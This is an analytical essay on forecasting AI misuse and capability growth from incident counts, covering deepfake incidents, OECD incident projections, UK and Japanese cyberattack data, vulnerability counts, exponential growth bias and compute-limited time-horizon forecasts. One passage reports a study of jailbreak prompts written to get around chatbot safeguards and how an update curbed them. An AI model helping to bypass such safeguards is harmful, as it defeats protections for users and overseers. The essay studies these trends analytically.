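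The researchers conclude that experts who know the industry should assign phases with a model's help, rather than leave this to the model alone. To illustrate this, they read the news reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the researchers already knew what had happened later. A proper test would give experts only the reports available on some past date and compare their judgment with later crash records.

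### The deepfake break of March 2022

Declarations about deepfakes are in high demand. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later The Guardian ran a headline describing the post as a study that had found fraud "on an industrial scale".

Their own analysis covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. An algorithm for detecting sudden changes in level found a break in March 2022, with the adjusted series low for the 60 months before and higher for the 43 months after. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023, so the researchers argue that their corrections revealed the change about a year before it became visible in the raw counts. Such early detection would be very useful to forecasters if it were reliable.

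Their explanation for the date is wrong. They say the break coincided with the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs. But the software index Ecosyste.ms dates Roop's public code repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. An appendix to their own paper describes Roop as the tool behind the "2023 viral explosion".

The break may be real even if the explanation for it is wrong, but its date also changes with modelling choices. The amount of exposure in the model depends on how quickly old tools are assumed to go out of use. When the researchers varied that assumption, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. When they let the algorithm divide the series more finely, the adjusted level from October 2021 to December 2022 was the same as in 2017 to mid-2020, and the jump came in January 2023. The raw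 counts rose at the same time, so in this version the corrections gave no early warning.

The early data are too sparse to date a turning point precisely. The paper's monthly averages imply only about 14 incidents in the first 60 months, so a few more or fewer news stories could shift the apparent turning point by months. Missing reports may also make the lag look longer than it was, since Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that early misuse on obscure forums received little coverage.

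The adjusted series is difficult to interpret for another reason. If *y* is the month's count, *ŷ* the count their model predicts and *E* the exposure, they define excess risk as

$$\ln\frac{y}{E} - \ln\frac{\hat{y}}{E} = \ln\frac{y}{\hat{y}}.$$

Exposure cancels out, leaving the ratio of actual to predicted incidents. The prediction accounts for exposure and searches, but it also includes a curve that can bend upwards over time. If deepfake harm accelerated steadily, that curve would absorb part of the acceleration, and that part would not show up as excess risk. So the adjusted series measures departures from an already accelerating trend, not incidents per use.

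Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from GitHub stars. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star is roughly a bookmark. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs and halved each star's weight every two years. The total is a reasonable guide to programmers' interest but a poor guide to how much the public uses deepfake tools, because people can use a commercial app without visiting GitHub. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used such an app in 2023 to make fake nude images of their classmates.

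The choice of denominator matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Because the number of stars had also grown, the adjusted risk was almost exactly average. If stars track use, each use of deepfakes had become less likely to cause reported harm, but that improvement may not be real if programmers' interest grew faster than use.

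Abraham and colleagues also looked for the effects of 22 laws, policies and other interventions. They found a large fall in risk after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020 and a large rise after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. Both comparisons used the three months before the event and the three months after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, each of those windows would contain about one incident or none. Platform rules may work where international declarations do not, as Abraham and colleagues infer from the TikTok result, but counts this small can't show it.

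Their forecasts for the next 12 months show how little the counts settle. They applied three standard methods to the same series:

| Method | Forecast incidents a month | Range | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Incidents stay near a new, higher level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | The recent rise continues |

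The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest, and their ranges do not overlap. The researchers give an average of 9.3 but recommend planning for several scenarios, which is the better use of the results. Despite these problems, the counts still show that recorded deepfake incidents rose from about one every five months before mid-2020 to 13 a month in 2025. Neither the raw nor the corrected counts show how much of that rise came from more use, more harm per use or more reporting.

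### Extending incident counts to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extrapolates a larger series directly. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, over 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper uses exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight, to project three scenarios for 2030. Incidents exceed 2,500 a month in the worst scenario, reach about 1,000 in the middle scenario and fall below current levels in the best.

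In the forecast's scenarios, unchecked adoption leads to the worst outcome and strong oversight to the best. But the monthly counts don't measure how strict regulation was, so its effect is an assumption added to the extrapolation. The forecast also treats the monitor's counts as if they tracked harm. This requires the monitor to keep recording about the same share of incidents through 2030, or at least that share to keep changing as it has in the past. The monitor counts accidents and hazards as well as misuse, so even a correct forecast of its total would not be a forecast of misuse.

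The worst case also grows more slowly than the past trend. The count rose from 20 a month in mid-2018 to 500 at the end of 2023, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, the monitor would record over 15,000 a month by 2030. The worst case of 2,500 implies a doubling time of between two and a half and three years. A slowdown may well be realistic, since newspapers have limited space and readers lose interest in familiar kinds of incident. But this slowdown comes from the forecasting method, and fitting a pure exponential to the same data would give a worst case at least six times higher.

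The level of any such forecast also depends on which incident collection it uses. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from three collections: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so these are not each collection's full totals, but the 24-fold difference between the largest and smallest still matters. A forecaster who switched from the smallest collection to the largest halfway through a series would see a large increase even if the number of children harmed had not changed.

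Cebrian and colleagues give one example of a change in the harm rate that is easier to believe. They examined over 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, from December 2022 to December 2023. The number of prompts rose until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 to make them harder to use, and then it fell. A company can apparently reverse a rise in misuse attempts within months, although the curve for what would have happened without the update is itself an extrapolation.

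### The British attack figures of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted cyberattacks had increased significantly since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

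UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes "several" incidents since September involving tools that search for weaknesses and exploit them without human direction. It adds that two such tools, Artex and Cairn, became freely available during the year. Free tools would let more attackers strike, which raises exposure. But investigators who have just learned to recognise these tools will also find more cases, which raises the share reported. "Several" is also too vague to calculate a growth rate from.

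The centre's annual figures are more precise but no easier to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the totals for the year to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives those for the following year.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing the centre's help | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
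| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, incidents needing help fell by 21%, and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. Depending on which count they chose, someone could argue that attacks rose slightly or fell sharply over the same two years. The latest figures also end the day before the reported autumn rise began.

The fall in nationally significant incidents from 204 to 80 is doubtful. In April 2026 the centre's head, Richard Horne, said it was handling four a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 80 in five months. The centre may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne's figure may have been out of date. Until someone explains the difference, the drop is poor evidence that serious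 attacks became rarer.

Detection also changed. Enrolment in the centre's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible break-ins, rose by 52% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. This growth could have increased total reports by helping organisations discover more attacks, while reducing serious incidents by helping them stop some attacks early.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

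Japan has much better data. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on the news site Nippon.com. From 1 April to 16 October 2026 the commission received 2,094 breach reports, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The table combines that total with the monthly figures in Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*.

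| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Between July and September, the daily number of reports was doubling about every three and a half months. It then rose fivefold within weeks. If that rise were exponential, reports would be doubling about every ten days and would exceed 10,000 a day by Christmas. It was more plausibly a sudden jump, perhaps because attackers adopted a new tool or broke into a few large suppliers.

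A legal duty to report keeps the share of breaches reported steadier than news coverage does, but it applies only once a company has discovered a breach. Alarming headlines in early October may have led many companies to check their systems and find older break-ins. The commission dates each breach by when the company reported it, so the older break-ins would appear as October cases.

One attack can also produce many reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes a single attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier that disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients. If each client had filed a breach report, their reports would make up 60% of the 830. It is unknown how many did, and a client could lose service without losing data. In an earlier case, reports of leaked national identification numbers rose from 334 to 2,052 in fiscal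 2024, which the commission attributed to a break-in at one supplier of personnel software, according to Jiji Press' *Personal Info Leak Cases Hit Record High in Japan in FY 2024* (2025). When several victims of one attack each report it, the "share reported" in the identity exceeds 100%.

A separate count suggests a real but smaller rise. The Japanese firm MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September and over four times the number in June, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting. October's total was therefore about 2.4 times September's, whereas the commission's daily figures rose fivefold. Counting a break-in at a supplier once instead of once per client could produce such a gap, although the two organisations probably differ in other ways too.

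The same summary cites David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, who compared Japan with the United States. Relative to population, Japan had about half as many reported cases as the United States from January to September, 43% more in October and 47% more in preliminary November data. Because the level stayed high in November, it is less likely that a one-off backlog of old discoveries caused the rise. But attackers can use the same AI tools against American companies, so better tools alone do not explain why Japan overtook the United States so quickly. Shared suppliers, easier targets or different reporting rules probably explain some of the change.

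It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the increase. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the commission counts leaks without recording which tools were used. People can miss AI's role in an incident or wrongly blame AI for one. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that people blamed AI attacks for recent outages at Microsoft, banks and US air traffic control, when the more likely cause was companies rushing out software updates to protect themselves.

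That article also retells a Reuters report about a company that tried to pay its attackers, who told it to wait until they "have capacity". If this is common, attackers are breaking in faster than they can collect ransoms, so a count of ransom payments would rise more slowly than a count of breaches.

The Japanese data are good evidence that successful attacks increased in autumn 2026, because the rise was large, appeared in two counts and seems to have lasted into November. But they don't provide a usable growth rate, because the size of the October jump depends on whether one counts attacks or victims, and nobody has published the number of attempts.

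### Counting software flaws before attackers use them

Forecasters can also look at an earlier stage, the weaknesses that attackers might exploit. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gathered data up to August 2026 on how quickly people and AI systems were making discoveries. It found the sharpest acceleration in published software vulnerabilities, flaws that could let an attacker into a system. The table compares several sources, and its last column scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

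| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI clearly helped find some of these flaws. METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, and 15 of the 36 cURL flaws showed some sign of AI involvement. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft flaws did. The rest may have come from unacknowledged AI use or from companies spending more on conventional searches because they feared AI attacks. METR also warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

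These counts have a similar exposure problem. A flaw enters the record when someone finds and publishes it, though it may have been in the software for years. If twice as many people search, the count can double even if the software stays the same. Many of the additional flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating.

VulnCheck, a security company cited by METR, found that the number of published software flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose 10%. The number known to be exploited per published flaw fell by about a quarter. Defenders may be finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them, or attackers may not have caught up yet. VulnCheck notes that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so it was too early to tell which.

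A rise in published flaws is an early sign that AI can help find weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute's network test is a sign that it can exploit them. Neither shows which weaknesses criminals will choose. According to UA.News, the autumn attackers in Britain mostly relied on weak passwords and poorly protected connections between programs. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that the NCSC's review of the preceding year also found that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. A forecaster using the vulnerability counts would have expected more attacks in 2026, but would have expected them to exploit newly discovered flaws, which the British attackers did not need.

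## When a slow start is mistaken for no progress

When reports of some AI harm stay near zero, or a new model seems hardly better than the last, people often conclude that nothing is growing. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have observed little of it so far.
2. If it were growing, they would have observed much more by now.
3. Therefore it is not growing.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is usually easy to check, so the argument depends on the second, which is a claim about quantities. How much people should have seen by now depends on the starting amount, its growth rate and the share that people detect. Without at least rough figures for these, nobody can tell whether a lack of observations means anything.

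### When silence becomes evidence

Suppose, as in the earlier example of an apparent lag, that a new kind of misuse starts with an expected 0.02 reports a month. That rate either stays the same or doubles every six months. Adding up the monthly rate over *t* months gives the total number of reports to expect in each case:

$$F = 0.02\,t \;\;\text{(no growth)}, \qquad G = \frac{0.02 \times 6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/6} - 1\right) \;\;\text{(growth)}.$$

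If reports arrive at random around the expected rate, the chance of getting none at all is $e^{-F}$ without growth and $e^{-G}$ with it. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{e^{-F}}{e^{-G}} = e^{G-F}.$$

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Here it is how many times more probable the silence is without growth than with it.

| Months without a report | Reports expected without growth | Reports expected with growth | Likelihood ratio for "no growth" |
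|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 2.6 | 8 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 5.4 | about 120 to 1 |
| 36 | 0.72 | 10.9 | about 27,000 to 1 |

A year without visible progress provides almost no evidence against growth. Someone who initially thought growth was 90% likely should still think it 87% likely after that year. If there is still no visible progress, the probability falls to 52% after two years and practically zero after three.

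The ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected totals. A difference of three reports gives a ratio of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, which most people would accept as good evidence. In this example, the difference reaches three reports after about 26 and a half months.

How strongly a lack of reports counts against growth also depends on the assumed growth rate and the share of incidents reported. If one incident in 1,000 is publicly reported instead of one in 100, both expected totals fall to a tenth, and the ratio after three years drops from 27,000:1 to less than 3:1. If one in 100 is reported but incidents double every year instead of every six months, the ratio after three years is only 5.5:1. Three years without a report could therefore rule out fast growth while leaving it quite possible that incidents are growing more slowly or are reported less often.

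A few reports can reverse the result. By month *t*, the growing rate is $2^{t/6}$ times the flat one, so a report in that month favours growth by that factor. The two isolated reports in the earlier example, in months 14 and 22, together favour growth by a factor of 64. Dividing by 8.3 to account for the months without reports leaves almost 8 to 1 in favour of growth. The evidence is weaker if the flat rate might have been higher than 0.02 a month. Growth is only about twice as likely to produce the two reports as a steady rate of one report a year, which is the flat rate that fits them best.

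Likewise, a model's score of zero on a test with a floor effect is evidence against progress only if that progress should have raised the score.

### Why people expect to see growth sooner

People who picture growth as a straight line expect to see a lot of it early. The quantity in the earlier example, which doubles every four months, started at 1 and reached 8 after one year and 512 after three. On a straight line from 1 to 512, it would have reached 171 after one year. Someone who expected 171 and found 8 would probably decide the forecast of 512 was wrong.

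Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and estimated its value in 1979 if nobody intervened. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the series gives about 22,000. In some versions, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Neither showing them a graph nor asking for an estimate for each year in turn helped.

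The participants allowed for some compounding, but far too little. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report that if the true growth factor is $e^b$ a year, participants' answers fitted a factor of $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. For the pollution series, *b* is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and gets about 400 for 1979. In a later study that Teichman and Zamir cite, about a third of participants made a different error by ignoring compounding and multiplying the growth rate by the number of periods.

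Teichman and Zamir report Hanjo Hamann's criticism that the series in the 1975 experiment was not truly exponential and that pollution does not have to grow exponentially. A participant who expected pollution to level off may have been reasonable, since much real growth levels off. Later experiments avoided this problem by telling people the growth rate, and most still underestimated the result.

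### Experiments during the pandemic

In March 2020, American participants guessed how many coronavirus cases their country had had on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that the average guesses formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. This pattern makes the second premise seem plausible, because people who expect too much at the start will be too quick to take a low early count as a sign that nothing is growing. The experiment did not test that step directly, since it asked people to estimate cases and not to decide whether an outbreak was growing.

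In a second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine a constant pace and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the real curve than those of participants who had not read it. In a third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who worked up to it in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. Step-by-step estimates had not helped in 1975, but here each step matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number. Both the warning and the steps also raised support for social distancing.

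Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested four wordings of the question on 459 students at Swiss universities, giving each student one. The students read about a country with 974 cases that would grow to about a million in 30 days without intervention.

| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
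|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 21% |

Doubling times worked better than growth rates, and asking for a date worked better than asking for a quantity. To judge what a lack of reports means, one can therefore ask when the first ten should arrive instead of how many there should be by now.

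A logarithmic axis can help too. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, forecasts were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and at 34% they were still better than with an ordinary axis. At higher rates, the logarithmic axis mainly helped compared with ordinary charts whose scale had been stretched to fit a much larger outbreak, which makes early growth almost invisible. Plotting AI-enabled fraud on the same ordinary axis as all fraud would have the same effect.

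Other remedies helped less. Teichman and Zamir cite studies in which prizes of up to $75 did not improve accuracy and calculators did not eliminate the bias. Extra data can even make the bias worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers, and those who saw three gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. With more numbers, each step looks smaller. People also seem unaware of the problem. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants greatly overestimated the accuracy of their answers.

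One remedy is to report the inverse of the growing quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell exponentially than when they rose. AI researchers could report how fast the cost of a given task is falling.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In late 2024 many commentators said that AI progress had hit a wall. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* reports that headlines the next day in the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggested that progress was slowing. Having seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, the newsletter's writer had predicted in June that the next generation of models would disappoint, but later decided that this was wrong.

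Epoch AI has since estimated when the pace changed. It took the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. In the best fit, the bend falls on 8 April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to 15. Progress had therefore probably been faster for eight months by the time of the headlines. The date is uncertain, but the whole 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, comes before the headlines. The size of the increase is also uncertain, at between 1.3 and 3.1 times, because the lines are fitted to only 17 record-setting scores.

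GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, so the flat stretch may be partly noise, but anyone who followed AI in 2023 had good reason to think that the best models had stopped improving. The best score then rose by nearly 16 points in less than ten months, to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, so the sceptics were wrong to still think at the end of that year that progress had stopped.

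AI's progress was easy to miss because most people judge AI by everyday use, and better models no longer gave noticeably better answers to ordinary questions. Chatbots still failed to count the letters in "strawberry", while the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Companies were also releasing models more often. Almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but o3 came about three and a half months after its predecessor. Wagenaar and Timmers' result suggests that people underestimate growth more when it arrives in smaller steps.

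The Obsolete Newsletter accepts that the older way of improving models might have been hitting a wall just as reasoning models took over. Evidence of this would have been sound, but it could not show that AI progress as a whole was ending.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Forecasters who expect progress can still underestimate it by relying on an older, slower trend. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative.

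Cotra, who works at METR, changed her guess to over 100 hours because METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

Cotra's original forecast was reasonable given the evidence at the time. If time horizons grow from Claude Opus 4.5's nearly five hours and double every 165 days, METR's old estimate, they reach 26 hours by the end of 2026, very close to her median. The revised doubling time of 131 days gives 40 hours, and the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives about 110 hours. The choice of trend therefore changes the forecast about fourfold, more than the difference between her 20th and 80th percentiles.

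The new guess may have been too high. If the working week reported with METR's November update means about 40 hours, the result was well above her original median but only at the upper edge of her original range, and less than half the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. Still, the 12-hour estimate that prompted the revision was a single, very imprecise measurement, which is weak grounds for abandoning her original range.

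### When a lag becomes an excuse

Exponential growth looks flat at first, and so do trends that never take off. In the simulations of early COVID-19 outbreaks, for example, more than three-quarters died out. Someone who expects a surge can dismiss any flat line as the start of exponential growth, but a flat line is no evidence that a surge is coming, and if it lasts long enough, it is evidence against one.

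Someone who predicted exponential growth in incidents could explain three years without reports by assuming that only one incident in 1,000 is reported, rather than one in 100. They may be right, but if incidents double every six months, this delays the expected reports by only about 20 months. If there are still no reports by then, they must lower the share again or accept that growth was slower than predicted. Lowering the share after every failed prediction would make the forecast untestable.

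The fear that AI disinformation would disrupt the 2024 elections was a well-documented false alarm. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, and many more such incidents seemed likely to follow.

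The expected flood of AI election misinformation did not come in 2024. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED had collected of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found that half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, but its figure is consistent with the small size of WIRED's collection.

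If the warnings had been right, observers would have found far more than 78 cases, because many journalists, researchers and fact-checkers were looking for deepfakes. A fake video that reaches enough voters to change an election is also hard to hide. The low count is much weaker evidence about uses that are hard to recognise, such as AI-written comments or private messages. It also doesn't show that deepfakes in general had stopped spreading, since recorded deepfake incidents of all kinds reached 13 a month in 2025.

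Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who wanted to spread political falsehoods already had plenty of ways to make them, so a cheaper way to make more removed no important obstacle. This explanation does not involve a lag. If it is correct, better image and voice generators will not by themselves bring the predicted surge. Someone who still expects a surge has to say what else will change, such as AI becoming much better at persuading individual voters.

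In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI's effects on the economy. Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat advances in AI, useful products and adoption as separate stages. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to miss about two-thirds of cases after hospitals had adopted it.

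In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it had assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This is evidence against the suggestion that the economic effects were already large but hidden, because the researchers measured use directly and found little of it at work. Forecasters can also track whether companies are removing the obstacles that slow adoption.

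However, one survey cannot show how fast adoption is growing. Adoption would rise from 3.5% of working hours to 56% in four doublings, which could take two years or twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of earlier technologies to argue for slower growth. That history is reasonable evidence, but repeated surveys of working hours would be better.

### Choosing the test beforehand

To prevent excuses later, people on both sides can agree in advance which observation, by which date, would count against growth. In the worked example, they might agree to reject a six-month doubling time if the record contains fewer than five reports after 36 months. If reports do double every six months, the expected number is 10.9, and the chance of getting fewer than five is 1.6%. Without growth, the expected number is 0.72, and the chance of getting five or more is below 0.1%. The test is therefore unlikely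 to give the wrong answer if the assumed starting rate is right.

Waiting only for the first report would be a much worse test, because even without growth there is a 51% chance of at least one report within 36 months. Someone who expects a surge could present that report as the start of it.

The two sides also need to agree on who counts the reports and what share of incidents they expect the count to include. They should check that share independently, for example by surveying a sample of likely victims. If the check shows that the share is 0.1% instead of 1%, they can postpone the date by 20 months. They should not postpone it just because few reports have arrived.

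Cotra's forecast was easy to check because it specified a measure, a date and a range. The warnings about the 2024 elections would have been easier to judge if they had included a prediction of how many deceptive AI items fact-checkers would find by the end of the year. A forecast should also specify a second measure in case the first stops working. When Cotra revised her guess in February 2026, she already doubted that METR could make enough hard tasks to measure the best models' horizons through to December.

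## Where growth models fail for AI

Epidemiologists and market analysts developed growth models for things that spread from person to person until few people are left to reach. The models assume that the population is limited, that the process works the same way throughout, that what has already grown does not affect the growth rate, and that spread happens by contact. Forecasting a disaster from early counts also assumes that small events come before large ones. AI breaks all of these assumptions, but a model with a false assumption can still give good forecasts for a while.

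### No agreed ceiling

In an epidemic or a market, the limit on growth is a number of people, which researchers can at least try to count. Some kinds of AI misuse have a similar limit, such as the number of bank customers who could be defrauded. AI capability has no such population to count, and although a test has a maximum score, a model that reaches it has not necessarily reached the limit of AI capability.

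*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several levels at which AI capability might stop rising. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower limits might come from silicon chips, the neural network approach, or a lack of training data on skills that people find hard to put into words. Progress could also stall before reaching any of these limits. The ceiling may differ between kinds of work. Ord thinks performance may plateau on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check.

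A forecaster can ignore a distant ceiling on growth for a few doublings, but in AI a few doublings happen quickly. World solar capacity took seven years to double three times. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, three doublings take about eleven months.

### Growth that depends on what companies buy

AI progress depends on how much computing power and data companies pay for and how many research staff they employ. The past growth rate partly reflects their budgets, which can change.

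Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to nine.

The leading companies have partly avoided this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. They cannot do so for long. If a company had a tenth of the total and increased its computing power fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in just over three years. After that it could grow only as fast as total production. Speeding up production would be difficult, because companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

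Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to time horizons. In their model, the time horizon *h* depends on the product of *C*, the computing power used for training, and *B*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies improve *B* by running experiments, which use computing power *E*:

$$\frac{1}{B}\frac{dB}{dt} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{B^{\beta}}.$$

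The exponent β makes each improvement harder to find than the last. For *B* to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so the growth rate of *B* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. If *h* is proportional to $(BC)^{\gamma}$, and *C* and *E* both grow at rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$r = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

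The factors multiplying *g* are constant, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons, which doubles their doubling time.

The researchers checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, so *B* is fixed. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon rose in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a similar slope in both families. The researchers do not consider the result decisive. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

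They then applied the formula to OpenAI's plans, in which computing power grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this projection, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. The systems would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower pace. If time horizons double every 7 months before a slowdown and every 14 months after it, a milestone one doubling past the slowdown arrives 7 months late, and one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late.

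The slowdown in OpenAI's plans has not begun, so nobody can yet test the projected delays. So far, time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend behind the 2029 date. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, that trend would have reached a 40-hour week in late 2027, but METR's update suggests models had reached about a week by November 2026.

The projection also assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits experiments. If so, a million AI researchers would not help without more chips. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute the assumption.

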